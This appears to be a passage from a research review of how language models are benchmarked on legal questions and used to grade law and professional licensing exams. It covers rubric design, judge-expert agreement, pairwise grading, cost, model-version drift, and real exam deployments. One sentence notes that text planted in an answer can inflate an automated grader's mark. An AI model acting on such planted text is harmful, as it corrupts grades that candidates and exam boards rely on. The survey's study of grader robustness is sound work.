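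Later models are far better than GPT-4, but *LegalScope* (2026) still describes models' bar-exam results as widely debated and notes that models may have seen the public questions during training. Some researchers now test models on harder tasks. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 413 new research questions by practising American attorneys to 13 models released between February and June 2026 (newer models have come out since). With search tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available points but answered only 43% of the questions completely.

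### Why benchmarks adopted rubrics

Older legal benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions, which test a different skill from essays. In an experiment that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but not on essays. Other benchmarks counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. A common measure of this kind correlated with experts' scores at only .13 to .21 on legal summaries.

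Testing 13 models on 413 questions produces 5,369 answers, which is a lot for experts to grade. A judge model can grade them cheaply, but without a rubric it can be very generous. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about a couple who divorced, kept living together and then disputed lottery winnings. A judge gave the answer 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one. The answer had reached the expected conclusion but left out the motive for the divorce and most of the required statutes. The lower mark may not be the right one, since 15 of the 31 lost points were for statutes and another expert might have weighted them less. But the rubric lets readers see why the answer lost points and dispute the deductions.

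### One question from start to finish

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, some from real requests for advice and some in exam style. In one question, the owner of a car mortgages it to B, who registers the mortgage, and later hands it to C as a pledge for another debt. D repairs the car and keeps it because nobody has paid the bill. The task is to determine the order in which B, C and D get paid from the sale of the car.

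For each question, legal experts first write a reference answer and then the criteria, each weighted from −10 to 10, with negative weights for errors. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, uses the same range and reserves 8 to 10 for points an answer must include to pass. A second expert marks whether they agree with each *PRBench* criterion. Chen and colleagues had three experts work on each question in separate rounds and then combined their criteria.

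One model answered that D comes first, then B, then C, with a short explanation for each step. It cited no statutes. The judge checked each criterion separately and decided only whether the answer met it:

| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Cites article 456 of the Civil Code and states that a repairer's lien ranks above any earlier mortgage or pledge | 0 |
| States that a lien arises by law and ranks above earlier rights created by agreement | 8 |
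| Cites article 415 and states that the time of registration or delivery decides between a mortgage and a pledge | 0 |
| Cites articles 403 and 429 and identifies when a mortgage and a pledge are established | 0 |
| States that B registered before C received the car, so B ranks above C | 8 |
| Gives the order D, B, C | 10 |
| Error: reverses the order or ranks the lien too low | 0 (no error) |
| Has a clear structure with conclusion, legal basis and application | 0 |
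| Notes that the real order depends on complete records | 0 |

The answer earned 26 points. Chen and colleagues, like Sharma and colleagues, divide this total by the positive points available. If this rubric offered 50 positive points, the answer would score 52%.

The experts were supposed to put only one requirement in each criterion and not to test the same point twice. Yet three criteria combine a citation with a statement of law. The answer earned 8 points for explaining that the lien has priority, but none from the first row because it did not name article 456. It lost points in at least three rows for omitting article numbers. That penalty may be sensible for a lawyer, but it is heavy for a single habit, and readers cannot see it from the total alone.

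Chen and colleagues first tested the rubrics on three Qwen models of different sizes. They flagged a question if a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or if the scores barely differed. Software helped repair the criteria, and experts approved the changes. The team then dropped questions that still did not separate the models. This process removes vague criteria, but it may also remove sound questions on which larger models have no advantage.

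Drozdov and colleagues also weight criteria from 1 to 3, but their main measure gives no partial credit. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources check out. This rule suits legal research, where one missed exception can reverse the advice, better than it suits a test of minimum competence. It also makes the pass rate depend on how many criteria the experts split the answer into. Models passed 42% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15% on those with thirteen or more, although questions with longer rubrics may also be harder.

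### Agreement on a criterion, an answer and a ranking

A judge can rank AI systems well even if it often misjudges individual criteria, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of decisions. Chen and colleagues had three experts check six systems' answers to 50 questions. The judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79% of criteria, but they ordered 90% of the pairs of systems the same way. Each system's average came from roughly 950 verdicts, about 19 per question. A bar candidate's result depends on far fewer verdicts, so an accurate ranking of systems is weak evidence that the same judge could grade a candidate's essay.

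The validation studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | What they compared | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Single criteria | kappa .59 | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Ranking of 6 systems | 90% of pairs in the same order | Not reported |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Single criteria | kappa .72 | kappa .64 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Whole answers, pass or fail | kappa .71 | kappa .74 |
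| Shi and colleagues | Scores on sampled answers | correlation .72 to .86 | .84 to .88, each expert with the experts' mean |
| Swiss law exams | Whole answers | Closer to the other experts' mean than each expert was | correlation .70 |
| Greek bar exam | Ranking of systems | soft pairwise accuracy .86 | .85 |
| Brazilian judges' exams | Ranking of 23 systems | No human marks | No human marks |

In the legal research test, the judge seems to have graded single criteria about as well as one more attorney would have. It agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of criteria, while two attorneys agreed with each other on 83%. But a majority, like an average of several marks, is easier to match than a single grader. If attorneys err independently and equally often, a fourth attorney would match the majority on about 89% of criteria. (The 83% is described here as in the study's table. The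 study's text describes it as agreement with the majority, which would make the judge compare more favorably.) Whole answers are a harder test, because a single wrong verdict can change the result. The judge matched the majority on 87% of them, but there were only 45, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 94%.

The attorneys also included only questions with an answer objective enough for them to agree on. This makes a strict pass rule workable, but it excludes most questions with several defensible answers, which are difficult to grade in law exams.

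GPT-4.1 did well at judging individual criteria on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Nagl reports that the model's agreement with physicians on 34 shared criteria fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) checks an AI judge's marks for whole answers against those of legal experts. The benchmark contains 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich. Three language models each compare an answer with the professor's reference answer, without a list of points, and the lowest of their scores is the judge's mark. Three experts marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10 and differed by almost two points on average. When the judge was compared with each expert in turn, its mark was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two on 68% to 74% of the answers.

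That is a fairer comparison than most, because both sides are measured against the same target. It does not prove that the judge understands law better, because a grader who avoids extreme marks will often be closest to an average, and Fan and colleagues had tried several judges before choosing this combination. GPT-5 scored highest of the 35 models that answered the open questions, with 70 out of 100.

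*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the judge ranked systems as the experts did. Its measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes each pair of systems and compares how strongly the judge's marks and the experts' marks support one being better than the other. The judge scored .86, about the same as one lawyer compared with the other. However, the lawyers marked only five systems on each exam, which gives ten pairs per exam.

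The results of Chlapanis and colleagues also have the problem seen in GPT-4's bar exam result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.4 out of 10, above the average candidate's 7.8 and below the 8.9 of the top 5%, but software graded the model's answers, whereas the official committee graded the candidates'. The two lawyers graded five earlier systems on the 2024 exam, and all five scored below the average candidate. Chlapanis and colleagues call the human figures illustrative.

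*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás et al., 2026) reports only agreement between models. Four models used the official rubrics to mark 23 systems' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for future judges. The four rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's W of .98, where 1 means the same order every time. The marks differed more. The best system received 6.45 from one model and 7.43 from another, so with a pass mark of 6.5 its result would have depended on which model marked it.

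Pires and colleagues also gave a model the rubrics and had it write answers, which the judges scored 9.96 out of 10. This shows that the judges recognise an answer that follows the rubric, but not how they treat a subtle legal error or a good argument the rubric omits. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not the same as correctness and propose human checks as the next step. A benchmark on the OAB bar exam included a small check of this kind, using the official scores of three scripts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), on the Polish appeals-board exam, argues that being correct on average is not enough in law.

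### The case for comparing answers in pairs

All these benchmarks assume that experts express their judgment best through a rubric or a model answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against this. The researchers took 30 assignments of the kind large law firms handle, with expert rubrics, from the legal AI company Harvey. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each. For each assignment, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the same three answers in pairs. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

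| | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the pooled judgments with the intended order | .91 | .15 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics failed mainly because they did not distinguish between the answers. In about three quarters of the comparisons between levels, both answers earned the same points on a given criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognise depth or persuasive force that the criteria omit, which is Sadler's earlier objection to preset criteria. They also suggest that people may find it easier to compare two texts than to score one.

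The .91, however, reflects the combined judgments of about 17 lawyers for each pair of levels on each assignment. If each lawyer is right two thirds of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. An exam with one or two graders per script has to rely on individual judgments, where the advantage over the rubrics was 67% against 54%. More graders would not have improved the rubric results, because averaging cannot reveal a difference that the criteria do not measure.

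The main reply is that the quality levels were artificial. Nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers were better on the law. The instructions raised depth, precision, completeness and three other qualities together, whereas a real answer may be thorough but imprecise. They also made the answers longer, and in 99.3% of the comparisons the answer with the higher assigned quality level was the longer one.

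To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share who preferred the excellent answer fell from 70% to 44%. If length helps whichever answer is longer by the same amount, it explains about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage over chance, and that answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length. This is close to the rubrics' 54%, although the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. The longer versions may also have contained better analysis, so some of the drop may reflect quality rather than length.

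The artificial quality levels do not fully explain the small differences in rubric scores. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria concerned the qualities that the instructions had varied, mostly completeness. If the excellent answers were more complete, the scores should have differed more.

All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges also recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers in pairs than by scoring them. That order matched answer length so closely that a judge that always chose the longer answer would have recovered it almost perfectly. With the rubric, GPT-5.4 gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also more deductions (3.0 against 1.9), which cancelled the gain. Longer answers contain more text in which to find fault, but it is unknown whether those deductions were deserved.

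Nagl also replies that a grade should come with reasons and reflect a fixed standard, and a preference does neither. If a grader prefers one café answer to another, neither candidate learns that they overlooked Paul's phone, and both answers may deserve to fail. The result also depends on which answers are compared, which is the feature of relative grading that NextGen abandoned. Comparing each script with benchmark answers of known score could restore a fixed standard, and the grader could give a reason for each criterion, but Nagl notes that nobody has tested this. Pairwise comparison is a good choice for ranking AI systems, where no one has a right to reasons, if the researchers control for answer length.

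### Who writes the rubric, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues had three experts work on each question and paid each expert $44 to $74 per question. The total was about $154,000 for 872 questions, of which 649 were kept in the benchmark. That is about $237 for each question kept, or $12 for each criterion. According to Nagl, each question in Shi and colleagues' benchmark took about three expert hours, or about 2,550 hours for all 850.

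Drozdov and colleagues needed about four attorney-hours per legal research question, or 1,650 hours in total. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they were recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour if they worked at large firms. At these rates, the 1,650 hours would be worth between about $200,000 and $1.65 million.

Four hours of work on a rubric comes to about five seconds per script for an exam board with 3,000 candidates, but about 18 minutes per answer for a benchmark that tests 13 AI systems. Benchmark designers therefore have a stronger reason than examiners to limit the time they spend on rubrics.

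To save effort, Chlapanis and colleagues made a simple rubric by having lawyers highlight the important passages in existing model answers, without assigning points. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the lawyers from .72 to .86, but lowered agreement for some weaker judges, including Gemma 3 27B, which fell from .82 to .75.

A language model can also write the rubric. Nagl reports that model-written rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones. A benchmark of Korean bar exam questions may be a partial exception. A model derived its criteria from expert solutions, and attorneys reviewed 27% of them. The AI judge's scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about .8, and at .7 on hard questions, while attorneys agreed with each other at .93 on easy ones. Without a comparison with expert-written rubrics for the same questions, these figures do not show how much the use of model-derived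 criteria reduced grading quality.

According to Nagl, an expert solution alone does not give a model enough information to write a rubric, because it does not show how many points each step deserves, what a candidate can manage in the time available, which alternatives are equally good or which errors are worst. He would let a model draft the rubric if the draft marks where each criterion came from and the examiner reviews and adopts the result. For instance, the draft would label a criterion taken from the expert solution differently from a weight the model proposed.

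The review matters most when the same model drafts the rubric and then judges the answers. If the model overlooks comparative negligence in the café rubric, no row will mention Paul's phone. An answer that gives him full damages could then earn every point, and repeated runs of the judge would produce the same score.

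## Tests that expose where automated graders fail

A model can agree closely with examiners on average and still misgrade the few scripts that cause disputes. Average agreement also doesn't show whether grades change when an exam office runs the same model twice or replaces it with a newer one. To find these weaknesses, researchers have to look at individual answers or regrade the same answers under different conditions.

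### A gap in the Thai regulation

Akarajaradwong and colleagues held a mock Thai bar exam in early 2026 with 42 human candidates and eight language models. The three examiners, who wrote the questions and model answers, did not know that any candidate was a machine. All three examiners independently marked 15 of the answers (five candidates' answers to all three questions). Then 26 language models, which newer ones have since surpassed, graded the same answers. The examiners and the models worked from the same question, grading regulation, model answer and candidate's answer.

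The researchers chose three of the models for closer study before they saw any marks. This is how consistent they and the examiners were, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 together (10 answers) | .75 | .75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −.34 | .68 |
| All 15 answers | .36 | .77 |

A negative alpha means that the examiners disagreed more than chance would predict. Three answers to question 2 caused most of that disagreement.

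The question is about a company that replaced its directors in February 2012. The company registered the change, but the government had not yet published it when two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name on 1 March and kept them. In part (a), candidates decide whether the seller can demand payment from the company. The model answer is yes, because Section 1023/1 of the Thai civil code protects a seller who acted in good faith. Part (b) is about a similar purchase by the new directors.

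One candidate reached the right result on both parts and explained that outsiders could not have known about the change before its publication. The answer never cited Section 1023/1. It received these marks out of 10:

| Grader | Mark | View of the missing provision |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Decisive, so the reasoning earns minimal credit |
| Examiner B | 7 | Implied, though not named |
| Examiner C | 8 | An acceptable omission |
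| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Reasoning acceptable, not good |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Reasoning acceptable, not good |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Reasoning acceptable, not good |

The regulation has no rule for a correct result that omits the decisive provision. On the other two disputed answers, examiner A gave 1 and 2 while B and C gave between 6 and 7. A's general severity does not explain the gap, because A's marks averaged only about 0.7 points below the others' on the 12 undisputed answers, compared with 5.6 points on the three disputed ones.

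Most of the 26 models agreed with the majority. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave an average mark of at least 5, and 16 of those averaged between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's marks. Three more models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to examiner A, with marks of 0.5, 1 and 5.5, but no model consistently matched A's reading. The models' size, price and maker made no clear difference.

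An exam board that compared only the three models' marks would not have noticed a problem, because the marks differed by half a point on the answer above, too little to trigger a third reading under any normal rule. Examiners A and C were seven points apart on that answer. If the board chose the model that agreed best with the examiners' average, it would reject any model that graded as A did.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both readings as legitimate, but the strict one is harder to defend than they suggest. The model answer gives each part 5 points, and Section 1023/1 matters only in part (a). A grader who gave no points for part (a) could still have given up to 5 for part (b), which the candidate also got right. Examiner B, who was responsible for the question and its model answer, gave the candidate a 7. The models were therefore not clearly wrong when they failed to reproduce a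 mark of 1. The more serious problem is that their agreement hid a dispute among qualified examiners.

The study is also very small, and its 95% confidence intervals for alpha are wide, from −.09 to .71 for the examiners and from .54 to .91 for the three models. Three examiners are too few to show how common the strict reading is. If one examiner in 20 shared that reading, about a quarter of random groups of 26 examiners would include no one who did.

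The researchers skipped calibration because Thai examiners do not calibrate before each session and because it would have erased the differences they wanted to study. In an exam with calibration, graders would probably have found the dispute on a practice script and settled it with a grading note for both people and models.

### Reasons that do not match the answer or the mark

The models' written reasons were less reliable than their similar marks suggest. In the published translation, the answer above cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro credited it with Sections 1022 and 1023, and examiner A also described it as relying on Section 1023. They may have meant that the argument resembled those provisions. On another disputed answer, Claude wrote that the candidate relied on Section 1023/1, while Gemini wrote that the candidate had not named it. An examiner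 would have to read the script or search its text to find out whether the section number was there.

Two of the cheaper models had problems that an average could hide. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although its explanations covered the law in detail. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three disputed answers 7.5 or 8. It described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its explanations, but still placed them in the tier for good reasoning because the result was correct.

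### Failed judgments that scored 85 to 90

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Applicants for membership have two hours to write a judgment, which is worth 100 points. They need at least 50, and the judgment must not contain a "cardinal" error.

For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, researchers had three models write judgments in the 2025 exam, with a legal search system to help them. The official committee graded the results. So did GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is now far out of date. The committee's marks come first in each pair:

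| Criterion | GPT-4.1's judgment | Claude 4 Sonnet's judgment | Bielik 2.6's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic, or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
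| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee found fundamental errors in all three judgments, so they would have failed even with enough points. The committee put 29 points between the best and worst judgments, while GPT-4o put them within five points of each other and ranked Claude's above GPT-4.1's, so subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's marks would not have corrected them.

GPT-4o's instructions contained the eight official criteria, their maximum points and a list of 12 findings that a correct judgment should include. They did not assign points to the findings, describe what would earn a poor score on a criterion, or mention cardinal errors. The fourth criterion is listed in the paper's table as the validity of the reasoning, but in GPT-4o's instructions it was the precision and enforceability of the ruling.

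The missing weights mattered when Bielik's judgment was graded. According to the expected findings, the buyer should have asked a bidder to supply missing material under article 107(2) of the procurement law, but Bielik relied on article 107(3). The committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue, while GPT-4o called the substitution a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 of the 30 points for legal provisions.

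A rubric could have specified the penalty for that mistake. For instance, the examiners could have reserved 12 points for the duty to request the missing material and capped the total at 49 for any judgment that denied this duty. GPT-4o's own observation would then have been enough to fail Bielik's judgment.

The committee found that Claude's judgment cited non-existent provisions, but GPT-4o described those provisions as correctly referenced. Better weights would not have helped, because GPT-4o overlooked the errors. A grader needs access to the statute to catch invented articles, and ordinary software could at least check that each cited article exists.

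The comparison covers only three judgments, all written by AI, and the committee knew that AI had written them when it graded them. Its members said the judgments were so poor that knowing made no difference. GPT-4o marked no judgments by human applicants, so it is unknown whether it would have given a good one a clearly higher mark. The researchers also tried only one grading model and one set of instructions. A newer model might have done better with the same rubric, and GPT-4o might have done better with a more specific one.

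### Grading the same script again

Some systems change their marks on a second run far more often than others. *Explain Your Code* (2026), which examined students orally on their programs, graded 49 fixed transcripts repeatedly and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .999. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports five runs of three smaller models on 291 criteria. Their ICCs were between .79 and .87, but the models repeated their marks exactly on only 36% to 50% of the criteria. Marks typically varied by about 0.3.

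Variation between grading runs matters most to candidates when it changes whether they pass. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria and a 40-point scale. For 87% of the exams, the highest and lowest totals differed by at most 2 points. Almost 95% of the candidates got the same pass or fail result every time, but the other 23 passed on some runs and failed on others.

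Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, but some variation can remain even at zero. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues repeated their grading three times at temperature zero, Claude's grades were almost perfectly consistent (alpha .998), while GPT-5.4 Pro's were less consistent (.88).

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark school essays several times. For nine of them, the reproducibility of a single run reached .80 on a scale where 1 means no variation between runs. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the most accurate model's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters. Repeated runs can help an examiner find scripts whose marks vary between runs, but not scripts that get the same wrong mark every time.

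### Replacing the model

An exam board may want to keep one standard for years, while companies replace their models within months. Sunkavalli measured the effect of five such changes on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Change of model | Average shift in marks | Correlation with human marks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51, .51 |
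| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51, .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55, .56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47, .50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .50, .53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain. Newer models were not consistently stricter or more lenient. The correlations barely changed, so a board that checked only correlations could have switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 without expecting a problem. The next group of candidates would have scored 133 points lower than the last, even if they wrote equally well.

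A board can detect such a shift by having the old and new models mark the same small set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to reveal four of the five changes, but the smallest change needed about 100. The old model must still be available for this check. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4. A board that lost access this way would also be unable to rerun the original grader for an appeal.

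Moving every mark by the same amount can correct a grader's average, but it can't put two essays in the right order. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human marks. After such an adjustment, based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the human marks, which came from online practice platforms with little information about their graders.

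*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new model on a fixed set of answers before it grades anything important. If only the severity has changed, the operator can adjust the marks, but if the ranking has changed, the operator has to rescore the earlier answers. The operator should not use a model that can no longer distinguish between levels of quality.

A good rubric may make the choice of model less important. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when models graded exam answers with a rubric. Without one, scores rose and differed more from model to model. Sunkavalli's models used general criteria meant for many essays, which left them more room to differ. But even with a specific rubric, changing models can make a large difference. Given the Munich examiner's full marking scheme,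 GPT-5.1 agreed with him far less than GPT-5 did.

### Adding up the points

Models also make clerical errors, including the addition mistakes Nagl reports. A model could score all eight rows of the café answer correctly and still write a total of 7 instead of 6, so ordinary software should add up the points.

Software should also check the score for each criterion against its maximum. In the Polish experiment, GPT-4o gave Claude's answer 9 points for general style, which was worth at most 1, and 1 point for the wording of the ruling, which was worth up to 10. It had apparently swapped two fields with similar names. The total was unaffected, and the researchers' table shows the scores in the right places. In an exam with thousands of scripts, a program could reject such an output before anyone relied on it.

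### Agreement among models

A board might use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, or rewrite the criteria until several models agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the second idea with five models. They had one of the models rewrite the criteria on which the five disagreed most, without showing it any human marks.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the models (alpha) from .58 to .65. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria had almost no effect, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

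In the café rubric, for example, suppose the models disagree about whether "a café owner must take reasonable care" states a duty, and the row is rewritten to require the word "duty". The models will then agree to withhold the point, although most lawyers would award it. Examiners who clarify a criterion after arguing about real scripts have better information than Han and Kim's procedure used, so their changes might work better. The experiment did not cover exam answers.

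A second model is also less independent than a second examiner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automated graders on seven sets of essays, conversations and other texts with several levels of quality. In every set, the automated graders agreed with one another more than with the human marks. On essays by English learners, the average QWK was .38 between automated graders and .18 between automated and human graders.

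The graders also made the same mistakes. One of them, Jev, chooses from a list of permitted answers and writes no text. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the instructions, because the human raters had each dataset's original guidelines and the models had new versions of the criteria. Even that explanation would be a warning for exam boards, because their examiners share training and habits that the written rubric may not mention.

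Automated graders seem to agree with people more when they can check a criterion against facts. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On a criterion that the raters could verify, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. In a law exam, a second model is therefore more useful for checking whether an answer cites an article than for deciding whether an argument is persuasive.

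### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

Text planted in an answer can raise the mark an automated grader gives, and Nagl concludes that no rubric-based grader is yet robust against manipulation.

Nagl searched the literature up to 12 October 2026 and found no test of whether automated graders treat defensible alternatives and follow-on errors correctly, although German courts have overturned grades on both grounds. High average agreement does not show that graders handle such answers correctly, because these answers may be too rare in a sample to affect the average.

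Examiners could use pairs of nearly identical scripts to test whether an automated grader penalizes follow-on errors twice. In the piano case, Anna paid €2,600 for a replacement, so Ben owes her €600. A candidate who misreads the price as €2,900 and then correctly calculates that Ben owes her €900 has made one mistake. The examiner would have the same grader score this script and a correct version, then check whether the difference in scores matches the penalty for a single misreading. A grader that compares every line with the model answer may deduct points for the price and again for the result.

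A test of defensible alternatives needs pairs of scripts like Clara's and David's, which reach the same conclusion, one by a sound argument and the other by an unsound one. If the grader marks both down, it is probably comparing their conclusions with the model answer. If it accepts both, it is not checking the arguments. Several examiners would first have to agree on which arguments are defensible, without seeing the grader's marks.

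## Automated grading in live exams and the rules that govern it

Two American licensing exams used software to mark candidates' writing years before anyone tried GPT-5 on a law exam. Both have since dropped the tasks that the software marked, but they show how exam bodies divided marking between software and people when a licence depended on the result.

### The accountancy exam

The Uniform CPA Examination is the licensing exam for accountants in the United States. One of its four sections, Business Environment and Concepts (BEC), used to include written tasks worth 15% of the section score. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam is scored* (2017), a program scored most of the responses, and its developers calibrated it on marks from trained accountants. People graded a random 5% as a check and regraded the written tasks of every candidate whose score was close to the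 pass mark. According to another article in the journal, accountants had to mark new essays themselves until there were enough responses to build a scoring model.

The program was therefore the only grader for candidates who were well away from the pass mark and outside the 5% sample. The low weight of the tasks limited the harm from grading errors. If the program scored someone's writing 20 points too low out of 100, the section score fell by about 3 points. This could fail only a candidate near the pass mark, and people regraded the work of those candidates.

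The program assessed organization, development and use of language, but didn't check whether the accounting was right. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which develops the exam, announced in *Infrastructure changes to the CPA Exam in 2024* (2022) that it would remove the tasks. The longer text in FICPA's *AICPA announces 2024 infrastructure changes to the CPA exam* explains that the institute had expected software to soon judge accuracy as well as clarity, but research "has not advanced as expected". It also mentions the cost of the tasks, the delay they caused in reporting scores, and the need for space to test other skills. Testing of BEC ended in December 2023, according to NASBA's *CPA Evolution is Here!* (2024).

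The institute decided this in April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so its decision doesn't apply to current models, which can judge content to some extent. The mistake in the exam's design is still worth avoiding. Accountants wanted colleagues who communicate clearly and accurately, but for years the exam rewarded only clarity, which a program could measure.

### Patient notes in the medical exam

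In the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam, future doctors examined 12 people trained to act as patients. After each 15-minute meeting, they had 10 minutes to write a note with the patient's history, the findings, possible diagnoses and recommended tests. Physicians graded about 330,000 of these notes a year. *“Cephalgia” or “migraine”?* (Runyon, Harik and Barone, 2022) describes INCITE, a program the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) built to grade about half of them.

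INCITE searched each note for a list of expected concepts. If "nocturnal cough" was on the list, the program looked for that exact phrase, then for misspellings, and then for wordings physicians had marked as equivalent, such as "wakes up at night coughing". For the history and findings, each concept added a fixed number of points, which NBME had estimated from physicians' earlier marks. Separate rules scored the diagnoses and deducted points for implausible ones or for the wrong order. Runyon and colleagues chose this model because it let them trace any difference between two candidates' scores to particular phrases, though they knew a more complex one might predict the physicians' marks better.

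INCITE had the opposite limitation to the accountancy program. NBME's *Assessment of clinical skills* explains that scores depended entirely on content, and candidates didn't need to write full sentences. The notes also had separate boxes for findings and diagnoses, so the program didn't have to work out which was which. A legal essay has no such boxes, and its grader has to judge whether an argument in continuous prose is coherent, which neither program attempted.

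The exam began using the software in October 2019. According to ECFMG's *Computer-Assisted Scoring Coming to Step 2 CS* (2019), physicians also scored every note whose machine score was below the 50th percentile, and the exam averaged the two scores. Notes in the top half received only a machine score, which was a sensible way to save work because, if most candidates pass, a moderate error there rarely changes a result. In the bottom half, the averaging meant that a physician could not overrule the software. If INCITE missed an unusual but correct phrase and gave a note 40 points where a physician gave 60, the note got 50.

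The experiment lasted about five months. The pandemic interrupted the exam in March 2020 (*Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE*, 2021), and in January 2021 its sponsors abandoned plans to bring it back. The notice from USMLE (2021) attributes the decision to changes in medical education, practice and technology, not to any fault in the scoring software.

### Bar exams

Scheer, who chaired NCBE, wrote in *AI and the Bar Exam* (2025) that the organisation had not used AI in any live scoring as of summer 2025, and promised the states at least a year's notice before any such use. A few months earlier, McWilliams had written that NCBE was studying whether AI could give "secondary support to human grading". Light and Shoemaker mention no AI grader in their account of preparations for NextGen's launch in July 2026, and California's procedure for June 2026 relies on human graders.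 These statements cover only the main American bar exams.

AI grading is already sold for bar exam practice. Schlesinger (2025), of the test-preparation company Kaplan, promotes tools that give instant critiques of practice essays. Some law professors also use models for course grades. Jack Graves, who spot-checks ChatGPT's marks, told the ABA Journal that he had evidence of only one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions. Because he checks only a sample, there may have been more.

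South Korea may go further and use AI to grade written answers in its college entrance exam, a high-stakes exam, though not a professional one. Jung (2026), in *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*, reports that the National Education Commission wants to introduce written questions and is considering AI graders because fairness is the public's main concern. The commission plans to finalize the reform in March 2027.

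### Letting software mark only the safe items

If software grades only some answers reliably, an exam office could accept its marks on those and send the rest to people. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) tested this on a first-year exam at ETH Zurich. GPT-5 graded the handwritten solutions of 342 students in a little over seven hours, using the same rubric that teaching assistants had used.

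GPT-5's totals correlated with the assistants' totals at about .92 (R² = .85). Kortemeyer and colleagues consider this good enough for feedback but not for a high-stakes exam. Cope and colleagues' best correlation on an American law exam was only slightly higher, at .93.

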